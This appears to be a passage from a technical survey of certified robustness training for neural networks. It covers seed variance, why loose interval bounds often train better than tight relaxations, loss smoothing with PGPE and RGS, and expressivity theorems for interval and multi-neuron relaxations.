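| $\epsilon$ | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
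|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation in test accuracy was only 0.057 points. On a second data set, photographs of the Martian surface with or without frost, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. Le and Cao compare these figures with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness that give no confidence intervals. The largest improvement is 9.85 points, and Le and Cao conclude that such gains are unconvincing.

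Their call for confidence intervals is sensible, but the comparison exaggerates the problem for certified training. They trained all their networks ordinarily, with no term in the loss to control the certificates. De Palma's certified networks varied much less, and over six runs he could distinguish gains of about one percentage point from chance. The MNIST figures also come from radii at which the certified share falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 of radius, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift of only about 0.001, or 14% of the radius.

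Choosing the seed with the most certificates may not help on new data. Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and compared the ten networks' results on each. On MNIST, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. On the Martian images, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, at a radius where the seeds differed by only about 6 points, too little to rank them reliably with 50 images per half.

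## Why looser bounds often train better

Tight relaxations certify more inputs than loose ones on an ordinary network. But training with a tight relaxation often gives lower certified accuracy than training with IBP, the loosest of the common methods. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training, and their experiments document it most systematically.

### Five relaxations on the same networks

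They compared IBP, CROWN, DeepZ, CROWN-IBP (without the gradual shift to plain IBP) and the hybrid zonotope, which treats affine layers exactly but encloses each unstable ReLU in the same rectangle as IBP. They certified each network with the same relaxation they had used to train it.

The table is for a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$. Tightness is the area under a curve that plots the share of images each relaxation certified against the radius, so a larger area means a tighter relaxation. The curves come from an ordinarily trained network of the same design, while the other columns describe the networks after certified training.

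| Relaxation | Tightness on an ordinary network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| Hybrid zonotope | 1.76 | 95.1% | 87.9% | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 93.4% | 84.5% | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 92.5% | 87.0% | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 92.6% | 84.3% | 70.2% |

The last column is almost in reverse order of tightness. The IBP figure is the best of ten random seeds, which averaged 86.1%, while the others are single runs. This difference can't explain gaps of more than ten points. Across six combinations of network and data set (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10), IBP came first in five. The exception was a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

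All of these results are for large radii. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ on MNIST, the paradox mostly disappears. DeepZ certified 94.9% on the convolutional network, compared with 94.6% for IBP, and 92.5% on a fully connected network, compared with 89.5% for IBP.

The DeepZ network withstood PGD on almost as many images as the IBP network, but DeepZ could certify far fewer of them, so much of its deficit may be a lack of proof rather than of robustness. Distinguishing the two requires testing all networks with the same stronger verifier. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BAB on a smaller convolutional network. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, MN-BAB certified 77.23% of MNIST images after IBP training and 66.69% after training with DeepPoly, which computes the same bounds as CROWN. The DeepPoly-trained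 network was in fact less robust, since an attack left it correct on only 66.70% of images, almost exactly the share that MN-BAB certified.

### Better weights exist, but training misses them

These results are consistent with the theorem that a strictly tighter relaxation has an optimum at least as good as that of a looser one, because gradient descent may not find the best weights.

Jovanović and colleagues also certified each network with the other relaxations. The hybrid zonotope is strictly tighter than IBP, so on the IBP-trained convolutional network it certifies at least IBP's 86.8%. Training with the hybrid zonotope itself reached only 83.7%. On the fully connected MNIST network, the hybrid zonotope certifies at least 74.0% after IBP training, but only 57.0% after hybrid zonotope training. IBP training therefore found weights that suit the hybrid zonotope better than those found by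 training with the hybrid zonotope itself.

CROWN has a similar problem, certifying 74.0% of images on the convolutional network trained with DeepZ but only 70.2% on the one trained with CROWN. (The CROWN and DeepZ column headings in the paper's table appear to be swapped, judging by the paper's main results and the accompanying text.) The next question is why these losses are hard to minimise.

### Bounds that jump

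Part of the answer is that some bounds are discontinuous in the weights. Jovanović and colleagues show this with a network of three layers: an affine layer that adds a parameter $w$ to the input, a ReLU, and an affine layer that adds 1. The output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

For $w$ between −1 and 1, the smallest output is 1, at $x = -1$. The ReLU's input lies between $l = w - 1$ and $u = w + 1$, so the unit is unstable.

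CROWN chooses its lower line by comparing $u$ with $-l$. For $w \le 0$ it uses the flat line $z \ge 0$ and gets the exact bound of 1. For $w > 0$ it uses $z \ge x + w$, which is smallest at $x = -1$ and gives a bound of $w$. As $w$ passes zero, the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum stays at 1.

DeepZ gives its lower line the slope $u/(u - l) = (1 + w)/2$. At $x = -1$ the line has the value $(1+w)(w-1)/2$, so the bound is

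$$\frac{1 + w^2}{2},$$

which falls to ½ at $w = 0$ but never jumps. IBP uses $z \ge 0$ throughout and returns the exact value, 1.

At $w = 0.1$, CROWN's bound is 0.1 and its slope is 1, so a gradient step to raise the bound increases $w$. The bound is much better at $w = 0$, a short step in the other direction, but the slope doesn't reflect this. When a gradient step crosses a jump like this, the loss can suddenly get worse, and the gradient on the far side may lead away from the better region.

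The hybrid zonotope's bound also jumps, but because it suddenly becomes tighter. Suppose the network has two copies of the unit above and outputs their difference, which is always zero. While the unit is unstable, the relaxation lets each copy range from 0 to $1 + w$ independently, so the lower bound is $-(1 + w)$, which approaches −2 as $w$ approaches 1. At $w = 1$ both copies become active, the relaxation treats them exactly, and they cancel. The bound jumps to 0, while IBP's stays at −2.

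IBP's bounds are continuous because they involve only sums, products and ReLUs of bounds from earlier layers. DeepZ's bounds are also continuous, but proving it requires checking the points where a unit switches between stable and unstable. As $l$ rises to 0, the slope $u/(u-l)$ tends to 1 and both of DeepZ's lines approach $z = \hat z$, the rule for an active unit. As $u$ falls to 0, the slope tends to 0 and both lines approach $z = 0$, the rule for an inactive unit.

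Jovanović and colleagues also found jumps in real training by evaluating the loss at 500 points along the gradient direction for each of 100 images. The hybrid zonotope had most of its jumps early, while many units were still changing stability. CROWN had more of them later, because more of its units stayed unstable. The finished networks had far fewer jumps under the relaxation used to train them than an ordinary network has, but they still performed poorly, which suggests that the damage happened earlier in training.

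To test the effect of jumps more directly, they deliberately loosened IBP in two ways. One version widened every interval before a ReLU by a constant $\omega$ on each side. The other widened it by an amount that varied between 0 and $\omega$ in a sawtooth pattern, with $F$ jumps per unit change in the bound. The sawtooth version is tighter but discontinuous, and changing $F$ alters the number of jumps with little effect on tightness. The table gives the mean certified share over four seeds on the convolutional MNIST network.

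| Widening | $\omega = 1$ | $\omega = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80.0% | 73.4% |
| Sawtooth, $F = 1$ | 81.8% | 78.3% |
| Sawtooth, $F = 10$ | 80.8% | 75.6% |
| Sawtooth, $F = 100$ | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| Sawtooth, $F = 1000$ | 57.0% | 11.3% |

The extra tightness helped when there were few jumps, but training collapsed to a trivial classifier when there were many. This is good evidence that discontinuity can do harm, although a larger $F$ also makes the gradients much steeper, because the sawtooth limits move $1 + \omega F$ times as fast as IBP's between jumps.

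### Sensitivity to small weight changes

DeepZ is continuous but still had the lowest certified share in the first table, so discontinuity can't explain its result. Jovanović and colleagues propose a property called sensitivity to explain this case. To define it, they shift the first layer's weights by $\delta$ along the gradient, keep all other weights fixed, and write each bound as a function of $\delta$. The sensitivity is the highest degree that the polynomials in this function can have.

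IBP only adds limits, multiplies them by fixed weights and applies ReLUs, so its bounds are piecewise linear in $\delta$ and its sensitivity is 1. DeepZ also multiplies by $u/(u - l)$, whose numerator and denominator both depend on $\delta$. Even in the one-unit example, this turned a constant into the quadratic $(1 + w^2)/2$.

In deeper networks the degree can grow very fast. An affine layer adds up to $M$ fractions with different denominators, where $M$ is the layer width, and their common denominator can have $M$ times the degree. At the next ReLU, the slope combines two limits of this degree and then multiplies an expression of the same degree, which triples it. The result is an upper limit of

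$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}, \qquad B = \lfloor L/2 \rfloor - 1,$$

where $L$ counts affine and ReLU layers separately. The fully connected network in these experiments has five affine and four ReLU layers, so $B = 3$. With $M = 400$, the width of its largest layer, the limit is about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$. CROWN has the same limit. CROWN-IBP takes its hidden limits from IBP, so its sensitivity grows only as $M^{B+1}$, and the hybrid zonotope's is 1, like IBP's.

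A function of high degree can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck. But these degrees are worst-case limits that ignore the coefficients, so a bound of very high degree might still be almost straight over the range that matters. The plots in which gradient descent gets stuck with DeepZ, or reaches a discontinuity with CROWN, come from small random networks that the researchers chose because they illustrate the problem well. The case that sensitivity hurts training is therefore weaker than the case that discontinuity does.

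Removing these faults one at a time didn't help much either. If CROWN always uses the lower line with slope 1, it no longer switches between lines, but a new jump appears where a unit becomes inactive. Using the same line for inactive units removes that jump but makes the relaxation extremely loose. Jovanović and colleagues tried many such modifications, and none beat IBP.

They also repeated the MNIST comparison with other initialisations, learning rates and optimisers and with less training data, and report the same conclusions throughout. That claim holds for the convolutional network, where IBP led DeepZ by at least 16 points in every variation, but it is overstated for the fully connected network. With one common initialisation, IBP, CROWN-IBP, DeepZ and CROWN all certified between 58% and 62%, and with a doubled learning rate CROWN-IBP beat IBP by 70.3% to 61.1%.

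### Lee's smoothness analysis

In 2021, Lee, Lee and colleagues reached a related explanation through a different analysis in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*. Backsubstitution bounds the margin from below by $A x' + B$, where $A$ and $B$ depend on the weights. IBP is the special case where every line is flat and $A$ is zero. In the one-unit example, $A$ is 0 for IBP and $(1+w)/2$ for DeepZ, while for CROWN it jumps from 0 to 1.

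Gradient descent works best when the gradient changes little from one step to the next. Lee and colleagues proved an upper limit on this change for two sets of weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. For each rival class it has the form

$$2\epsilon\,\|\nabla_\theta A\| \;+\; R\,\|\nabla_\theta A(\theta_2) - \nabla_\theta A(\theta_1)\| \;+\; C\,\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\|,$$

where $R$ bounds the size of the inputs and $C$ depends on the network and the relaxation. For IBP the first two terms vanish, and what remains is proportional to the length of the step. For other relaxations, the limit depends on how strongly $A$ reacts to the weights.

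This is only an upper limit, so it does not prove that tight relaxations have rough losses. It also assumes that the gradient of $B$ changes smoothly. Jovanović and colleagues object that CROWN, CROWN-IBP and the hybrid zonotope violate this assumption because their bounds are not even continuous.

The measurements fit the theory better than the proof alone gives reason to expect. Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 while gradually raising $\epsilon$ to $8/255$, and measured how much the loss varied along each gradient step and how well successive gradients agreed.

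| Training | Loss at the start | Test error at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.64 | 73.19% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.20 | 75.82% |
| Extended Wong–Kolter | 0.85 | 73.91% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 1.20 | 70.92% |

The tighter bounds started with lower losses, but this advantage disappeared as $\epsilon$ grew. The loss varied much more along the gradient for CROWN-IBP and Wong–Kolter than for IBP. However, Wong–Kolter finished less than a point behind IBP, so this variation did not hurt its result very much in this run.

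The method in the last row modifies CROWN-IBP by making many of the lower lines flat, so that $A$ depends less on the weights. It started at the same loss as CROWN-IBP, and therefore with similarly tight bounds, but its loss was about as smooth as IBP's and it ended with the lowest error of the four.

### Over-regularisation and adaptation

An older conjecture is that tight relaxations regularise the network too strongly. This is consistent with the clean accuracies in the first table, which were about 92.5% for CROWN and DeepZ training and 95.9% for IBP training. But an optimiser that gets stuck at poor weights would also lower clean accuracy, so these figures are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

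Another partial explanation is that networks adapt during IBP training so that IBP's bounds on them become tight, as Gowal and colleagues observed and Mao and colleagues measured. In the first table, the share of images that withstood the attack exceeded the share certified by 2.9 percentage points for IBP and 17.2 points for DeepZ. A method's tightness on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to its tightness at the end of training. Adaptation explains why IBP's looseness does so little damage, but not why training with CROWN or DeepZ should produce a less robust network.

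### Averaging the loss over the weights

If the shape of the loss is the problem, then smoothing it should let tight relaxations win. Balauca and colleagues tested this prediction. Instead of the certified loss $\mathcal L(\theta)$ at the current weights, they minimise its average under small random changes to all the weights:

$$\mathcal L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb E_\eta\big[\mathcal L(\theta + \eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

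This method adds noise only to the weights and only during training, whereas randomised smoothing adds noise to the input and certifies an averaged classifier. The trained network runs without noise, and an ordinary deterministic verifier checks it. The averaged loss may not be an upper bound on the robust loss at $\theta$, but the final certificates don't depend on that loss.

The paper proves that $\mathcal L_\sigma$ is continuous and infinitely differentiable, even where $\mathcal L$ jumps, as long as $\mathcal L$ does not grow too fast. If the weights are bounded, $\mathcal L_\sigma$ is also Lipschitz. The paper also claims that averaging makes every local minimum shallower, but the proof assumes noise so small that the loss outside the dip around the minimum has no effect. Nothing guarantees that the minima stay in the right place. On a small convolutional network, noise with $\sigma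 = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ removed a false minimum from the CROWN loss, while ten times as much noise made the loss almost flat.

The one-unit network shows how averaging helps. CROWN's bound is 1 for $w \le 0$ and $w$ for $w > 0$. Averaged over Gaussian noise in $w$, its slope becomes

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{w}{\sigma}\Big) - \frac1\sigma\,\varphi\Big(\frac{w}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The first term is the average of the ordinary slopes, and the second comes from the jump. At $w = 0.1$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the averaged slope is about −0.20, while the original slope is 1. A step that raises the averaged bound therefore lowers $w$, towards the region where the bound is 1.

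Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network. One of the two approximations, PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), needs only loss values. It draws random changes $\eta$, evaluates the loss at $\theta + \eta$ and $\theta - \eta$, and estimates the gradient from

$$\nabla \mathcal L_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E_\eta\big[\eta\,\big(\mathcal L(\theta + \eta) - \mathcal L(\theta - \eta)\big)\big].$$

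If a jump lies between the two points, it shows up in the difference. But the method explores only one direction per pair of points, and networks have far more weights than the method has pairs. With 256 evaluations per step, some runs took over a week on eight graphics processors, even for networks with 5,000 to 7,000 weights.

The faster approximation, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at a few perturbed weight settings. Two samples were enough in the experiments, which made it up to 40 times faster than PGPE. In the one-unit example, however, it estimates only the first term of the slope, $\Phi(0.2) \approx 0.58$, so it moves $w$ in the wrong direction. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not generally recover the gradient of the averaged loss when the original loss is discontinuous.

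### Whether tighter relaxations then win

The table compares IBP and CROWN on the small network, first with ordinary gradients and then with PGPE. Each figure is the share of test images that MN-BAB certified.

| Data set and $\epsilon$ | IBP, gradients | CROWN, gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
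| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in all four settings, though by less than half a point at the larger radius on each data set. CROWN with PGPE also beats ordinary IBP training at the smaller radii, but ordinary IBP remains the best method in the table at the larger ones.

The reversal is also partly due to IBP getting worse. IBP scores 3.2 to 4.2 points lower with PGPE, depending on the setting, so PGPE is a weak optimiser for a loss that was already smooth. The starting point may also matter, because Balauca and colleagues started PGPE from adversarially trained networks, on which IBP's bounds are extremely loose, whereas their ordinary IBP runs used an initialisation designed for IBP.

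The clearest support for the optimisation explanation comes from comparing CROWN training with and without PGPE. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, PGPE raised CROWN's certified share by 7.6 points. On a network with about 1,100 weights, at $\epsilon = 0.1$, PGPE raised it from 68.47% to 85.00%, while ordinary IBP training reached 82.46%. Both CROWN runs used the same relaxation and architecture, so the run without PGPE ended with much worse weights than were available.

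PGPE does not need a differentiable bound, so it can also train with verifiers that gradient-based training cannot use. With α-CROWN, the version of CROWN that optimises its lower lines, the tiny network reached 85.15%, too small a gain over CROWN to mean much. Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest training methods designed for multi-neuron relaxations as a next step in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024).

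RGS made larger networks feasible. The next table is for CNN5, a convolutional network with 166,000 to 1.2 million weights, depending on the data set. MTL-IBP is one of the mixed losses that work around the paradox in practice by combining IBP with an attack.

| Data set and $\epsilon$ | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN | CROWN with RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 96.25% | 95.95% | 97.15% |
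| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.81% | 53.16% | 54.91% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 13.92% | 18.07% | – | 19.73% |

CROWN with RGS has the highest share in every row, ahead of a carefully tuned MTL-IBP. But there was little paradox to explain at these small radii, since plain CROWN already beat IBP, by almost eight points on CIFAR-10. RGS added another 1.75 points there. Because RGS cannot detect jumps directly, its gains may come from steadier gradients in a loss with many small local minima. MTL-IBP on the much larger CNN7 still certifies more images, and CROWN's bounds take too much computation to train a network of that size.

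At large radii, smoothing was not enough for CROWN to match IBP. On CIFAR-10 at $8/255$ with CNN5, CROWN with RGS certified 25.25% of images, while IBP certified 29.12%. Balauca and colleagues suggest that networks need strong regularisation to be certifiable at such radii, and that CROWN provides too little. Their figures only partly support this explanation, which is the opposite of the older conjecture. The CROWN network withstood attacks on just 25.93% of images, and MN-BAB certified nearly all of those, so the network lacked robustness rather than certifiability.

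They then started the same training from the IBP-trained weights. The certified share rose from 29.12% to 29.25%, and on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$ from 87.71% to 88.69%, level with MTL-IBP. Training with the smoothed CROWN loss could therefore preserve and even improve a good network at large radii, although it did not produce one from its usual starting point. Balauca and colleagues leave open whether discontinuity, roughness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox. In 2026, De Palma still attributed the success of the loosest relaxations to their relative smoothness and continuity.

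## Which functions certified networks can represent

Much of the trouble with tight relaxations comes from optimisation. With a perfect optimiser, certified accuracy would depend only on whether a suitable network exists. Ordinary ReLU networks with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, but a certified network must also have bounds tight enough to prove the required property.

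### One classifier, several networks

The bounds depend on how a network computes its function. The running example has the margin $1.5 - |x|$ in favour of class A, so its answer changes at $x = \pm 1.5$. Now move the points where its two units switch on:

$$m_c(x) = (1.5 - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - c), \qquad 0 \le c < 1.5.$$

The original network has $c = 0$. For every $c$, the margin is positive exactly when $|x| < 1.5$, so all these networks give the same answer at every input, but their interval bounds differ. At input 0 with radius $r \ge c$, IBP lets both units reach $r - c$ at once. This gives the lower bound $1.5 + c - 2r$, which is positive when $r < (1.5 + c)/2$.

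| $c$ | Radius up to which IBP certifies input 0 | True radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.45 | 1.5 |

IBP certifies the inputs −3 and 3, which have class B, at every radius below 1.5 for any $c$. With $c = 0$, no choice of weights lets IBP certify all three inputs at radius 1. With $c = 1$, it certifies all three, so the obstacle was the fixed biases rather than IBP.

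For any radius below 1.5, some $c$ is large enough, but no single $c$ works for all those radii. The answer therefore depends on whether one chooses the network before or after the radius. The general theorems below differ in the same way, which is why they do not contradict each other.

### Universal approximation with interval bounds

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that networks with nearly exact interval bounds exist for every continuous function. Let $f$ be continuous on a closed and bounded set $\Gamma$ of inputs, and let $\delta > 0$. Then there is a ReLU network $n$ such that for every box $B$ in $\Gamma$,

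$$[\,l + \delta,\; u - \delta\,] \;\subseteq\; n^\#(B) \;\subseteq\; [\,l - \delta,\; u + \delta\,],$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the minimum and maximum of $f$ on $B$, and $n^\#(B)$ is the interval that IBP returns. For a box that contains a single point, this is the ordinary approximation theorem. The network may depend on $f$ and $\delta$, but one network serves all boxes.

Suppose the perturbation boxes of training examples with different labels do not overlap. For two classes, some continuous function is then 1 on all the boxes of one class and −1 on all the boxes of the other. By the theorem with $\delta = \tfrac12$, there is a network on which IBP certifies every training example. Interval bounds therefore do not rule out 100% certified accuracy on such a training set, though this does not guarantee accuracy on new inputs.

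The theorem also applies to the margins of an already trained network. Branch and bound could hardly certify De Palma's adversarially trained teacher, but there is another network with almost the same margins, and IBP certifies that network on every image where the teacher's worst-case margins exceed $\delta$. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training doesn't find such a network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

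The construction cuts the range of $f$ into slices of height $\delta/2$. For each slice, a small network returns 1 where $f$ is well above the slice and 0 where it is well below. The sum of these outputs, times $\delta/2$, approximates $f$ up to a constant. On a box $B$, the networks for slices well below the minimum of $f$ return exactly 1, and those for slices well above the maximum return exactly 0. The networks for slices in between return the interval from 0 to 1, which is correct because $f$ crosses those slices. The bounds lose precision only in the few slices near the minimum and maximum, and each of these adds at most its height, $\delta/2$, to the error.

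The network for a slice is a sum of bumps, cut off at 1. Each bump equals 1 on a box whose corners lie on a fine grid, and falls to 0 before the next grid points. One bump per grid cell would be enough to approximate the function at single points, but not to bound it over boxes. If $B$ covers parts of two neighbouring cells, each cell's bump is 0 somewhere in $B$, so IBP adds two lower limits of 0 and gets 0. The construction therefore also includes bumps for larger grid boxes, and a bump that covers both cells has a lower limit of 1 on $B$.

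This makes the network enormous. With $M$ cells along each of $m$ coordinates, there are $(M(M+1)/2)^m$ grid boxes, and each slice may need a bump for many of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so even two cells per coordinate give $3^{3072}$ boxes, a number with more than 1,400 digits. The proof shows that a network exists, but not that anyone could build it. Baader and colleagues leave open how large such a network has to be.

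### The difficulty of finding one

In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to almost every activation function in use. They call a function squashable if it never decreases and levels off at different values on the left and right, or if copies of it can be combined into such a function. ReLU is squashable because $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x))$ rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. Multiplying the input by a large number turns this ramp into an approximate step, and steps can be combined into bumps. A bump built this way takes $4m + 2$ ReLU units instead of $10m - 3$, but the number of bumps still grows exponentially with the dimension.

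Wang and colleagues then asked whether a fast construction is possible. They considered the problem of computing, to within $\delta$, the range over all inputs of a network whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. If $\delta$ is at least ½, the problem is trivial because the answer "from ½ to ½" is always acceptable. They proved that it is NP-hard for any smaller $\delta$. Their reduction turns a 3-SAT formula into a network whose maximum is above $\tfrac12 + \delta$ if the formula has a solution, and at most $\tfrac12 - \delta$ otherwise. A similar reduction, from the problem of deciding whether a formula is true for all values of its variables, shows that the range problem is also coNP-hard.

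Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can convert every network into one that computes nearly the same function and has interval bounds within $\delta$ of the exact range, even if the original network is already robust. If such a method existed, a single IBP pass through the new network would approximate the range closely enough to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

This is a worst-case result about converting arbitrary networks, so it does not show that small networks with good interval bounds are rare. Training also requires less than the conversion does, because the bounds only need to have the right sign on boxes around the data, not be accurate on every box.

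### What interval bounds cannot do

Nearly exact bounds are always possible, but exact bounds sometimes aren't. Mirman, Baader and Vechev studied these limits in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021). The main theorem in the journal version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022), is that no ReLU network can compute a non-invertible function in a way that makes IBP exact on every box. The simplest such function is $|x|$, which takes the same values on both sides of zero.

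To see why $|x|$ fails, suppose a ReLU network computes it, and let $t$ be a small positive number. IBP gives each neuron one interval on the box $[-t, t]$ and one on each half, $[-t, 0]$ and $[0, t]$. An interval's upward and downward reaches are how far it extends above and below the neuron's value at $x = 0$. For the input, each reach on the whole box is the sum of the corresponding reaches on the halves. Affine layers preserve this relation because they only multiply reaches by fixed weights and add them.

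ReLU also preserves the relation when $t$ is small enough. If the unit's input at $x = 0$ is positive, the reaches stay the same, and if it is negative, they all become zero. If it is exactly zero, ReLU removes the downward reach in all three boxes and leaves the upward reach unchanged. The relation therefore holds at the output. If IBP is exact on both halves, each interval reaches up by $t$, so the interval on the whole box reaches $2t$, even though $|x|$ never exceeds $t$ there.

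The argument does not rule out increasing functions, because their halves extend in opposite directions and the sum is correct. No ReLU network of any size can compute the running example's margin, $1.5 - |x|$, exactly and with exact interval bounds on every box, for the same reason as $|x|$.

A second theorem concerns classification, where only the sign of the margin matters. Mirman and colleagues call a robustness task complete if the verifier must certify every box inside an open region around each point, not only boxes up to some fixed smaller radius. They prove that for a data set of three points on a line, IBP fails to certify at least one of the required boxes for every feed-forward ReLU network, whether dense, convolutional or residual.

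Regions of different classes must touch in such a task, since otherwise the universal theorem would supply a network. A continuous margin must be zero at a shared border, so boxes close to the border have worst-case margins close to zero. The universal theorem fixes $\delta$ before it provides the network, and gives no guarantee for boxes with a worst-case margin below $\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ gives a network with a guarantee for more boxes, but still not for those even closer to the border. The family $m_c$ behaves the same way.

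Networks with one hidden layer are limited even at a fixed radius. Mirman and colleagues consider points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, where the network must output exactly 1 or −1. They prove that for any $\alpha$ up to 1, if there are at least $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points, no such network lets IBP certify all of them at radius $\alpha$. For example, at $\alpha = 0.5$, IBP cannot certify all the points if there are nine or more.

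This happens because a unit such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - c)$ stays active for all larger $x$. The function has to change direction at every point, and each change adds weight from units that never switch off on one side. So the interval at one end of the row widens as the row gets longer, even though the output there is still only 1 or −1. A deeper network can cut off the earlier units with a second ReLU, as the bumps do. The limit comes from the interval analysis, since one hidden layer is enough to classify all the points robustly.

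### Tighter relaxations of single neurons

In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked whether tighter relaxations remove these limits. They considered continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. A relaxation can express such a function if some finite ReLU network equals the function everywhere and the relaxation's bounds on that network are exact for every box. This is stricter than the universal theorem, which allows an error of $\delta$.

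For functions of one variable, tighter relaxations do express more:

| Relaxation | All monotone functions | All convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| CROWN with a fixed lower line | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron, one whole layer jointly | yes | yes | yes |

A network can represent an increasing function under IBP as a sum of steps, each made of two nested ReLUs. Every step is lowest at the left end of an input interval and highest at the right end, so adding the steps' bounds gives the exact bounds of the sum. With a multi-neuron relaxation, one hidden layer is enough for any piecewise linear function of one variable, because the relaxation computes the convex hull of the whole layer and the output is linear in that layer.

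The triangle relaxation also gives exact bounds for more networks that represent the same function than CROWN with a fixed lower line does. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and $-x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ both equal $|x|$. If $x$ is between −1 and 1 and the lower line is always $z \ge 0$, the first form has the exact lower bound of 0, but the second is bounded below only by $-x$, which falls to −1. The triangle also includes $z \ge x$, so the second form is at least as large as both $-x$ and $x$, and its lower bound is 0.

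A convex function with $k$ bends can be written as a linear term plus one ReLU per bend. Each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, which gives $2^k$ choices, and the triangle is exact for all of them. Baader and colleagues find that, with the flat lower line, exactly one network without a linear term works. They suggest that training with a tighter relaxation might therefore produce better networks from the same architecture, if someone solves the optimisation problems.

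With two variables, the triangle relaxation's advantage over IBP disappears for $\max(x, y)$. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computes this function with exact triangle bounds on every box, even though it is monotone and convex and its exact range on a box can be read off from two corners. The result also covers IBP and CROWN, since they are never tighter than the triangle relaxation.

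The proof zooms in on the line $x = y$, where the function bends. A finite network has finitely many boundaries at which its units switch. Around some point on the line there is thus a small box in which every unit either is stable or switches exactly on $x = y$. Inside such a box, the authors show that they can replace the whole network, however deep, by one with a single ReLU unit and no looser triangle bounds:

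$$\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y).$$

After rescaling, both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The unit's input, $x - y$, then lies between −1 and 1, so its chord gives the upper bound $y + (x - y + 1)/2$, which reaches 1.5 at $x = y = 1$, although the true maximum is 1.

For a square box of side $s$ on the line $x = y$, the bound for this one-unit network overshoots by $s/2$. This error shrinks with the box, so the impossibility of exact bounds does not contradict the universal theorem, which also covers $\max$. That impossibility alone does little to explain low certified accuracy, because certification requires only a positive lower bound on the margin.

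### Relaxing several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation is exact for the one-unit network above. It can use the unit's inputs $x$ and $y$ separately, and since $x \le 1$, the unit's output is at most $1 - y$. Adding $y$ gives the exact maximum of 1. Because the network has one hidden layer, the joint relaxation of that layer is also exact on every other box. The multi-neuron relaxation therefore improves on the triangle under the same strict definition. Mao and colleagues extend the example to the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1 by computing $\max(\max(x_1, x_2), x_3)$ and so on.

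They also prove that no relaxation of this kind is exact for all networks. The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation computes the convex hull of each whole layer jointly. For any convex polytope of inputs with more than one point, and any error $T$, there is a ReLU network on which even this relaxation's lower bound is at least $T$ too low.

Their construction works with a single input $x$ between −1 and 1. The first layer computes $u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$ and $u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the rest of the network computes

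$$f = |u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - \tfrac12|,$$

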